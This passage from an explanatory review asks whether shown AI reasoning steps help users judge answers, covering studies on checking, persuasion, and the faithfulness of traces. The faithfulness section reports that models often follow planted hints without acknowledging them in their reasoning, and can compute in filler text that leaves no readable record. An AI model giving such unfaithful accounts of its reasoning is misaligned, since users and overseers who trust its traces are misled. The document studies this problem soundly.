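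Several features of the study probably made errors easier to notice than they would be in everyday use. The participants knew they were looking for errors. They also read six versions of the same solution, some flawed and some sound, and could compare them. The solution had only four steps, while hidden reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The participants came from courses taught by the principal investigator, so they may have been more comfortable with such problems than most users are.

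The study also doesn't examine how errors in the steps relate to errors in the answer. All the unaltered traces ended in the right answer, and Lim and colleagues don't say whether the planted errors changed the answers that participants saw. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject any answer. The results show that students can usually notice a planted error in a short trace when asked to look, but not that this helps them decide which answers to believe.

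In one of the trust ratings, participants said how likely they would be to verify reasoning in each format before using it in a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). The direct format averaged 1.84 and the other five between 2.30 and 2.64, so participants were less inclined to verify reasoning that came with more steps. That is reasonable if they had already checked the steps, but it is risky if they had only read them.

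### From a bad step to a rejected answer

Sun and colleagues did ask people whether they accepted the answers. They recruited 68 participants online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed each person six factual questions, along with an assistant's answers and reasoning. The reasoning was sound for half the answers and contained a planted flaw for the rest.

Participants rejected 14 per cent of the answers with flawed reasoning, more than double the 6 per cent they rejected when the reasoning was sound, but they still accepted the other 86 per cent. Flawed reasoning also lowered their average trust in the information from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5, and their confidence in their decisions from 5.77 to 5.47 out of 7.

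A single sentence about certainty had a slightly larger effect. Participants accepted 96 per cent of answers when the assistant said it was confident in its reasoning, 91 per cent when it said nothing about certainty, and 84 per cent when it said it was unsure. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when the participant clicked a button.

The 86 per cent figure doesn't necessarily mean that people read carelessly. In the Miami example the answer is right in both versions, and someone who knows where Miami is has good reason to accept it even if the reasoning is wrong. Participants' comments fit the checking view. Many described going through the logic, and one said they wouldn't trust the answer if they found something "wrong in one of the steps". But no group saw the answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether seeing reasoning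 improved anyone's decisions, or support the researchers' statement that incorrect reasoning lowered trust more than showing none.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked each of 308 participants in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants answered after seeing the response of a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both an explanation and sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

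| Shown with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With bare answers, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Comparing the rows is more informative. Without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points, as they should if they help users check the answer. But they also raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points, when checking should have lowered it. Sources without an explanation had the expected effect in both cases, raising agreement with right answers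 by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which made them easy to catch. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its own figures, 213 million people in Brazil and 430 million on the continent, put the share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent.

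That gap is evidence that some readers check, and that checking changes their decisions. However, the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the questions. When an explanation disproved its own answer, participants still agreed with the answer about 70% of the time. Theta's explanations were also post-hoc, meaning they came after its answers. Readers might check a trace more because the answer comes last, or less because there is more to read.

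### Knowledge, time and motive

Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct solution. The others must share a language or a set of mathematical rules with that member, have enough information, and know enough to recognise a solution they couldn't have found. The member with the solution needs the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. When an assistant shows its steps, the reader has to do most of the work of demonstrating that the solution is correct.

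A reader may understand every step and still lack the knowledge to check one of them. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. One question involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square that follows. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first and found the error only by checking sources. Someone who doesn't know the size of a Go board could recheck the doubling and find nothing wrong.

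Checking also takes time. In the main experiment, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but opened none. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. People who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources don't necessarily explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

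Readers of a long trace could save time by checking only the steps the answer depends on, but they would have to know which ones those are. Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues often disagreed about which step was most important, even in traces of about four steps. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

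People's motivation to check is easier to change. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and the higher rate reduced overreliance. Kim and colleagues paid a flat $3.75, so their participants had no financial reason to spend extra time checking a source. People with their own money or health at stake might check more.

Even so, a person can have good reason not to check. Fok and Weld give the example of someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and has an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If that person is unsure of an answer, it is sensible to defer to the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. As an assistant becomes more accurate, a reader has to check more answers to catch one error, so the effort of checking any single answer is harder to justify.

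## The view that shown steps persuade more than they inform

Orderly steps can persuade readers who never check them, whether or not the steps are right. The persuasion view holds that this is most of what shown steps do. It predicts that showing steps will make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, and that people will trust an assistant more after reading its steps without judging its answers any better.

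### Judging a message by its surface

The view has roots in the psychology of persuasion. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argue that how much thought an audience gives a speech determines whether it succeeds through its substance or through the speaker's appearance and demeanour. People who think carefully about a message take the "central route", in which they examine the arguments, compare them with what they already know and think of arguments of their own. Those who give it less thought take the "peripheral route" and apply a simple rule, such as agreeing with experts.

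Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, drew a similar distinction between careful ("systematic") and rule-of-thumb ("heuristic") thinking. She had people read a message containing two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable communicator. Those who expected to discuss the topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) cite two earlier experiments in which less involved people gave more weight to the credibility of the source.

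According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), people think systematically only if they are both able and motivated to. Heuristic thinking needs much less of either because it uses cues that are easy to notice, such as a communicator's credentials. In an earlier chapter on heuristic persuasion, Chaiken also counts surface and structural features among these cues. A reasoning trace is long, has ordered steps, and often uses technical vocabulary, and people can notice these features even if they can't follow the reasoning.

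However, long messages can persuade careful people too. In Chaiken's experiment, the extra arguments persuaded people who had a reason to think about them. If readers agree more with a longer trace, they may have followed the additional arguments or merely noticed how many there were.

### Thinking as a sign of competence

A display of "thinking" can suggest competence without containing any reasoning about the problem. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people in the United States told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings. The chatbot replied to each with a short suggestion.

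For two of the three groups, a panel first displayed one or two sentences of "thinking" for five seconds. One group read that the chatbot aimed to give expert guidance, and the other read that it aimed to be supportive. GPT-4o wrote these sentences from a prompt that asked for the chatbot's values and intentions, not its reply. The researchers used the same prompt for the suggestions in all three groups, so the promise of expertise didn't change how the model produced the advice.

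People who read the expert version rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for "understanding and trust", compared with 61.7 among those who saw no thinking. But only one of the four statements behind that score is about trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. The two groups' direct ratings of its competence were 5.58 and 5.19 out of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

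The pause may also have contributed, because the group that wasn't shown thinking saw no panel. One participant liked that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem". Another wrote that the thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", but the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write that its responses would rest on reliable knowledge.

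These results suggest that a statement of good intentions can improve people's impression of an assistant. They don't show that such a statement makes people accept bad advice, because the study didn't measure whether the suggestions were good.

### Ease mistaken for understanding

Reading a clear explanation can also change how people see their own ability. When each sentence leads smoothly to the next, readers may take the ease of reading, which psychologists call "processing fluency", as a sign that they have understood. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier findings that fluent explanations increase people's sense of understanding without improving their comprehension, and that people often mistake outside information for their own knowledge.

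Suppose a shopper reads that €36 is 90 per cent of a coat's old price, and that 36 ÷ 0.9 = 40. Both statements are easy to follow, and the shopper may feel ready for the next discount problem, but might still try to solve it by adding 10 per cent to the sale price. The hard part of this problem is choosing the method, and reading a solution doesn't require anyone to do that.

Fluency and signs of competence would therefore lead to different errors. Readers who take the steps as a sign of competence would overrate the assistant, while those misled by fluency would overrate their own grasp of the problem and may see less need to check the answer or ask for help.

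### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

The clearest test of persuasion is whether showing steps makes readers agree more, even when they have good reason to discount the steps. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) created such a situation with an invented hiring task. The researchers recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers and paid them 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

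Each job candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A statistical formula weighted these ratings by 1, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively to determine whether hiring the candidate was correct. Participants could infer the pattern from ten past hiring decisions. For each new candidate, they made an initial decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They received no feedback between rounds.

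In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had only the ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw the rating for personality fit. The AI never had that rating, and the researchers told participants so. Chen and colleagues call such information "unique human knowledge", private, tacit or context-specific information that an AI system cannot observe or reliably infer.

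The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three displays. The no-reasoning group saw an animation and the words "AI is thinking", the brief-reasoning group saw one line of argument for the recommendation, and the extensive-reasoning group saw three. The text appeared word by word, as it does in many chatbots, and the animation lasted about as long as the brief reasoning took to appear.

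| Display | Agreement with the AI, without the third rating | Agreement with the AI, with the third rating | Gain in accuracy from the third rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Once they had the third rating, all three groups agreed with the AI less often and made much more accurate decisions. But people who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often than those who didn't, and they gained less accuracy from what they knew.

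The effects are small. Over 20 decisions, the rise in agreement from 77.3 to about 81.5 per cent is less than one extra agreement per person. The accuracy gain shrinks by 2.0 to 3.2 points, or about half a correct decision per person. Effects this small could still matter to an organisation that makes thousands of decisions with AI advice, but they are far from showing that people abandon their own judgement.

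Shortening the reasoning didn't remove the effect. Agreement was almost the same with one line of argument as with three, which Chen and colleagues note conflicts with earlier research on persuasion. It also contrasts with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people were more confident in longer explanations. One argument may have been enough to make the AI look competent, or participants may have stopped reading after the first.

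### What the hiring result can support

The AI's arguments could be correct but incomplete. In one example, the candidate had a rating of 1 for education and 3 for experience. The AI recommended against hiring, noting that the company had rejected someone with the same experience rating and a higher education rating of 4. Participants could confirm this in the ten past decisions. Checking the steps would reveal no mistake, because the problem was that they left out the personality rating. The steps may have drawn attention to the two ratings they discussed and away from personality, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

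Participants also read summaries rather than raw reasoning traces. The full reasoning from the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was too long for the task, so the researchers used a language model to shorten it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the decision-maker were still working it out. For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". These instructions produced persuasive summaries, and a trace with hesitations and false starts might persuade people less.

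"Trust" in the paper's title refers to agreement with the AI in the final decision, which is a measure of reliance. This includes cases where a participant's first decision already matched the AI's. Some of the extra agreement could reflect learning, since reading the AI's reasoning for many rounds may have taught people to compare candidates with past cases the way the AI does, bringing their own first decisions closer to the AI's.

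The smaller gain in accuracy from the first 20 rounds to the second 20 is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people had only the two ratings that the AI had. People who saw reasoning therefore started out slightly more accurate, which would shrink their gain even if they ended up as accurate as everyone else. The higher agreement in the second 20 rounds is better evidence of persuasion, because it doesn't depend on the starting point.

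### Higher trust without higher scores

Fernandes and colleagues tested shown steps on harder reasoning problems. Their 559 participants in the United States answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat beside each one. They had to prompt the AI at least once per question and could ask unlimited follow-up questions.

One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw a reasoning summary with the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI models were right half the time. They expected both the trace and the summary to raise participants' scores.

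| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average confidence in each answer, out of 100 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Type-2 area | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

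Summaries and full traces both raised trust, but neither raised scores. The summary group scored about as well as the group that saw only answers, and the full-trace group scored worse. All three groups overestimated their scores, on average by 1.7 to 2.4 questions.

Participants also got no better at giving higher confidence to their correct answers than to their incorrect ones. The type-2 area, which measures this, was only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing and didn't differ significantly between groups. The Brier score was worst with full traces, and even the best group average was worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by reporting 50 per cent confidence every time.

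The main objection to the full-trace result is that this group also used a different model. OpenAI doesn't expose GPT-5's full reasoning, so the researchers used the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for full traces and GPT-5 for the other two groups. The models scored the same on the ten questions, but their style and errors may have differed, and GPT-5 might have given better replies to follow-up questions.

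The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues designed it to make people engage with the trace and form a tentative answer before seeing the AI's. They argue that this should have helped the full-trace group, which makes the lower score more striking. That is plausible, but hiding the answer could also have made the task more confusing or led some people to proceed without seeing it. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading a full trace from the effects of the model and the button.

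The comparison between answers alone and summaries avoids both problems, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale and left scores almost unchanged. This fits a pattern that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes in earlier research on AI advice, where explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions that people and AI make together.

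Summaries could have changed what people did without changing their scores. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so accepting more of them could lead someone to correct one mistake but also give up one correct answer, leaving their total the same. The finding on trust supports the persuasion view, but the scores alone don't show whether people accepted more of the AI's answers.

### Did easy reading make people overconfident?

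People's estimates of their own scores were close to 8 in every group, and the differences could easily be due to chance. If easy reading made people think they had understood the problems, those who saw steps should have given higher estimates. The full-trace group overestimated itself most because it solved fewer questions. Confidence in individual answers was also almost identical in the full-trace and answer-only groups.

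Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless favour the fluency explanation, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They tested two factors, trust in the AI and "hedonic appeal", which covers how interesting, exciting and novel people found the chat. Both kinds of steps raised both factors. When the analysis included both factors, only hedonic appeal predicted how much people overestimated themselves. The estimated effect through hedonic appeal was about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of one question.

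This is weak evidence for fluency, because a chat can be exciting without being easy to read. A separate score on the same questionnaire, for qualities such as clarity and ease of use, was higher with full traces than with answers alone, but not clearly higher with summaries. People also rated the chat after estimating their scores, so those who believed they had done well may have rated it more generously. And summaries didn't significantly increase overestimation, so there was little increase to explain.

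Participants described using the chat in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35.3 per cent treated the AI as their main source of answers, including one who "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 20.8 per cent worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's. In the summary group, the figures were 27.5 and 28.6 per cent respectively. These differences could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't sort the answer-only group in the same way, so the figures don't show that steps made people defer more.

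People's reports of their own care are also an uncertain guide. Across all three groups, participants who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). Someone who feels they read the steps critically may simply be confident.

### When extra agreement is no mistake

Defenders of the checking view can reply that agreeing with an AI isn't an error when the AI is usually right. Someone who comes to accept a right answer they had doubted has made a better decision, even if a superficial feature of the steps persuaded them.

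The reply can be made precise for decisions with two options, such as whether to hire a candidate. Whenever the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose steps persuade the person to switch to the AI's side in some share of these disagreements, regardless of who is right. On average:

Change in correct decisions = share switched × (disagreements where the AI is right − disagreements where the person is right)

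If shown steps persuade people to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right, they help when the AI is more accurate than the person deciding alone and harm when it is less accurate. Cases where the person and the AI agree don't affect which is more accurate, because both are right or both are wrong.

Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 decisions and a person alone is right on 70. They disagree 30 times, and the AI is right in 20 of those cases. If the steps persuade the person to switch in a fifth of the disagreements, equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, the person gains four correct decisions and loses two. Suppose instead that the person has information the AI lacks, which raises the person's accuracy alone to 90 out of 100. They again disagree 30 times, but the AI is right in only 10 of those cases. If the person switches at the same rate, they gain two correct decisions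 and lose four.

Chen and colleagues built this reversal into their experiment by choosing weights that made the AI more accurate than people who had two ratings and less accurate than people who had three. So anything that generally pushed people towards the AI's answer would tend to help them in the first 20 rounds and harm them in the next 20. The experiment is therefore better evidence that showing reasoning pushes people towards agreement than that it is harmful overall.

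Everyday use can resemble either half of the experiment, depending on the question. A user who asks a capable assistant about unfamiliar chemistry probably knows little that the assistant doesn't, but one who asks whether to accept a job may know that a partner can't move or that the future manager was rude at the interview. In a conversation, the user can mention such facts and ask for a new answer, which Chen and colleagues' participants couldn't do. The researchers suggest studying such exchanges, although users would first have to notice that the assistant lacks relevant information.

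The reply justifies deferring to a good assistant, but it doesn't show that steps help anyone recognise one. In the example above, steps improve decisions only because the AI is more accurate, and they would persuade people just as much if it were less accurate. The stronger claim of the checking view is that steps raise acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Overall agreement rates can't confirm that claim, and neither can the finding by Palod and colleagues that traces led people to judge more answers correct.

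## The view that the steps misreport how the answer was reached

A reader can check every step of a trace, find no mistake, and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. On the misreport view, the steps are therefore a poor guide to when a model will fail. For example, an assistant may adopt the answer a user says they favour, but write an argument that doesn't mention that preference. Anyone who believes the argument will expect the assistant to give the same answer to a user with a different favourite, and may be wrong. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident in a model's decisions.

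Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. They either change the question and check whether the steps mention the change, or change the steps and check whether the answer changes too. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### Adding a hint to the question

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they added a bias to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

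Young's own version has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the answer moves to the hinted option, count the hint as an influence.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

When a question has only four options, a model can also choose the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

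Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the hiring experiment, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, the trace acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace was not a sign of full disclosure.

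### Hint tests on newer models

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 exam questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, according to a judging model, Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

A second scoring method searched each trace for words associated with the hint, and passed only the traces without those words to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. The table shows the results of both methods for each kind of hint.

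| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

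The methods differ most when the hint is an expert's opinion. The word search counted any mention of the expert, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified traces by whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Most traces probably mentioned the expert, but only about half presented the expert's opinion as a reason for the answer. Young did not compare either method with human judgements.

Results from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that models have become more faithful.

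The final reply discloses less than the trace does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The words appeared in the trace alone in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in both the trace and the reply in 32.4 per cent. Someone who reads only the reply would miss most of these mentions, and a reader of a summarised trace will see them only if the summarising model keeps them.

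Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, report the objection that hint tests demand too much, because written steps can be part of the reasoning without disclosing every influence on it. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option C, and the model might then find good grounds for C and write them down. The trace would report those grounds accurately but omit the hint that prompted the model to look for them. This objection is weaker against Young's results, because those hints pointed to wrong options, for which good grounds should rarely exist.

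More favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of the model's subsequent behaviour. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns whether the reasoning matches what the model does next, not whether it reports how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning can match the answer that follows and still leave out a hint that led to both.

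Readers also can't use average rates to decide whether to believe a particular trace. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a benchmark in which people labelled individual explanations as faithful or unfaithful. Automatic metrics matched those labels poorly, particularly when the model's answer was wrong, which is when a reader most needs a warning. Language models used as judges did best overall.

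### Editing the steps

Hint tests check whether the steps leave something out. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the steps that are shown affect the answer. They cut traces short after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace, the removed sentences had not affected it.

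On algebra problems, the steps changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time, but on three sets of science questions they changed it less than 10 per cent of the time. Without steps, the model got 28 per cent of the algebra problems right and between 82 and 96 per cent of the science questions. It seems to have relied on written steps mainly where it couldn't do well without them. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

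In another test, the researchers planted a mistake and let the model continue. One problem said that 30 per cent of a population owned a television and that 24 per cent of those owners had at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got the right answer, 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the trace, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. This showed that the answer depended on the written numbers.

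An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. It shows that the model didn't need the text, but the text could still be accurate if the model did the same calculation internally before writing it out. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that a trace is faithful.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, planted mistakes in correct solutions to maths problems by changing numbers, then had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 continue. When a model still reached the right answer, its text sometimes pointed out the mistake and corrected it, but at other times didn't mention it, so the written steps no longer supported the answer. A careful reader of those unsupported steps might reject a right answer.

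Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, to see whether extra computing time alone improved accuracy. They found no gain, but this result no longer holds for many models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 newer models with similar filler text. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on another. Some models can therefore do useful work that leaves no readable record, although the experiment doesn't show how often this happens while they write an ordinary trace.

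### Whether the steps are reasoning at all

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that people should not read intermediate tokens, the raw text a model produces before its answer, as thinking. Training usually rewards the model for a correct final answer, whatever text comes before it. That text may resemble human working because the model learned from human writing. A person's "aha" can mark a sudden realisation, but Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to assume that it does so in a model's output.

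Their main evidence comes from small models that they trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each trace the models produced was valid. Valid traces and correct paths were only loosely correlated. The researchers then trained other models on examples in which the traces had been swapped between mazes. These models did as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that the models benefited more from a consistent pattern than from the meaning of the steps.

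They found something similar with language models from the Llama and Qwen families, which performed better when trained on wrong steps paired with right answers than when trained on right steps. The length of a trace was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. A model trained on complex mazes often produced extremely long traces when given an empty grid, where the path should be obvious. In a study of human readers, traces from DeepSeek R1 were the most useful for training other models, but readers rated them the least interpretable. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, likewise concludes that traces help models perform but have no reliable meaning for users.

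These experiments show that steps can improve answers without being valid, but not that the steps in a commercial assistant are usually unrelated to its answers. The maze models learned one narrow task from an artificial format, while assistants learn from vast amounts of human explanation. The television example also counts against the broadest reading of the claim, because changing one number changed the result as the arithmetic required.

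Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but they argue that any match may be accidental and that users therefore can't rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer. They recommend checking the solution itself, personally or with a separate program. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian research institute, goes further and advises against relying on traces even to debug a model. That advice is hard to justify as a general rule when some models acknowledge most of the hints that influence them.

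### When an unfaithful explanation is good enough

Defenders of the checking view can accept much of this evidence and reply, as Fok and Weld do, that an explanation only has to let the reader confirm the answer. Suppose someone asks whether 8,633 is a prime number, and the assistant answers that it isn't, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. The number may have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may have followed a remark in the question. The reader can multiply 89 by 100 to get 8,900, then subtract 3 × 89 = 267 to get 8,633. This confirms that the number isn't prime, even if the trace misreports how the model found the answer.

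Suppose a woman asks whether to choose a fixed-rate or variable-rate mortgage, and mentions that her brother-in-law, who works at a bank, prefers the fixed rate. The assistant recommends the fixed rate because her payments would be predictable, interest rates might rise and she has little in savings. All three points are true, but there are good reasons to choose the variable rate too, so confirming the steps doesn't settle which is better. If the brother-in-law's opinion decided the recommendation, she may think two advisers agree independently when the assistant has followed him. She could test this by asking several times in new conversations without mentioning him. If the assistant then usually recommends the variable rate, its original steps left out the effect of mentioning him.

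Faithfulness also matters to readers who can't check the steps. A patient may be unable to assess an argument about how two drugs interact, but could understand a statement that the AI based its answer on a suggestion in the question. That statement might be the most useful part of the trace for the patient, and it is the kind that unfaithful traces leave out.

### Whether readers can tell the difference

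People seem to notice false explanations more easily when they can compare them with other responses. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who used AI to choose headlines. The researchers had instructed the model to falsify the explanations in some responses. When participants rated responses one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between types of response. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations below those with ordinary ones, but above those in which the AI merely claimed to have thought carefully.

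The ranking may reflect quality more than honesty, since a deliberately false explanation can also be less relevant or less well written. Sharma and colleagues assumed the ordinary explanations were faithful without testing them. They also measured stated trust, with nothing at stake for the participants. Still, the one-at-a-time ratings are closer to everyday use, where people usually see a single response.

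Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentence in a reasoning trace influenced a later one. They took traces for simple maths problems from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 and removed one sentence at a time to see which removals changed a later sentence. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 per cent. Technical education, familiarity with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40 per cent of the time.

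The test requires more than finding a logical source for a sentence. In one example, the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gave this distance didn't change it, probably because the distance also appeared in the problem, but removing "let me break this down step by step" did change it. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance would have identified a logical source for the statement, but not what prompted the model to write it at that point. The result is strong evidence that people can't predict how a model uses its own text, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why its final answer follows.

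Neither experiment tested whether readers could find a hidden influence, such as a planted hint. Reading more closely might not help them find one. In the mortgage example, the assistant could write the same three reasons whether or not the brother-in-law's opinion had changed its answer, and the woman would find out only by asking again without mentioning his opinion.

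## The view that readers need help to check

On the assisted-checking view, how well people judge answers depends largely on what they have to do with the steps they see, not only on whether the steps are shown. In maze tasks run by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI drew its path than when it described the same path as a list of turns.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should spend less effort on explaining models after the fact and more on interactive systems and on verifying what models produce. But they mean verification by qualified experts who follow set protocols, and most people who consult an assistant are not experts in the subject they are asking about.

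Designers have tried to help ordinary readers by laying out the steps more clearly, marking steps that look wrong, and making people think before they see or accept an answer. Others show an argument against the answer beside the argument for it.

### Laying out the steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared plain chain-of-thought text with three interactive formats. All three placed the problem and a list of its key figures beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. They differed in how they presented the steps:

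- Interactive chain-of-thought kept the steps in words and showed them one at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth.
- Interactive program-of-thought turned each step into a line of simplified computer code, with playback controls.
- The interactive graph drew quantities and results as boxes, joined by lines that stood for the operations.

The study used solutions of four to seven steps to school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard test set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted them into the formats. Most contained one labelled error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. Students at two American universities each read ten solutions in one format, nine of them flawed. With no time limit, they judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. The researchers analysed results from 125 students, after dropping four whose times were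 unusually short or long.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive chain-of-thought | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive program-of-thought | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
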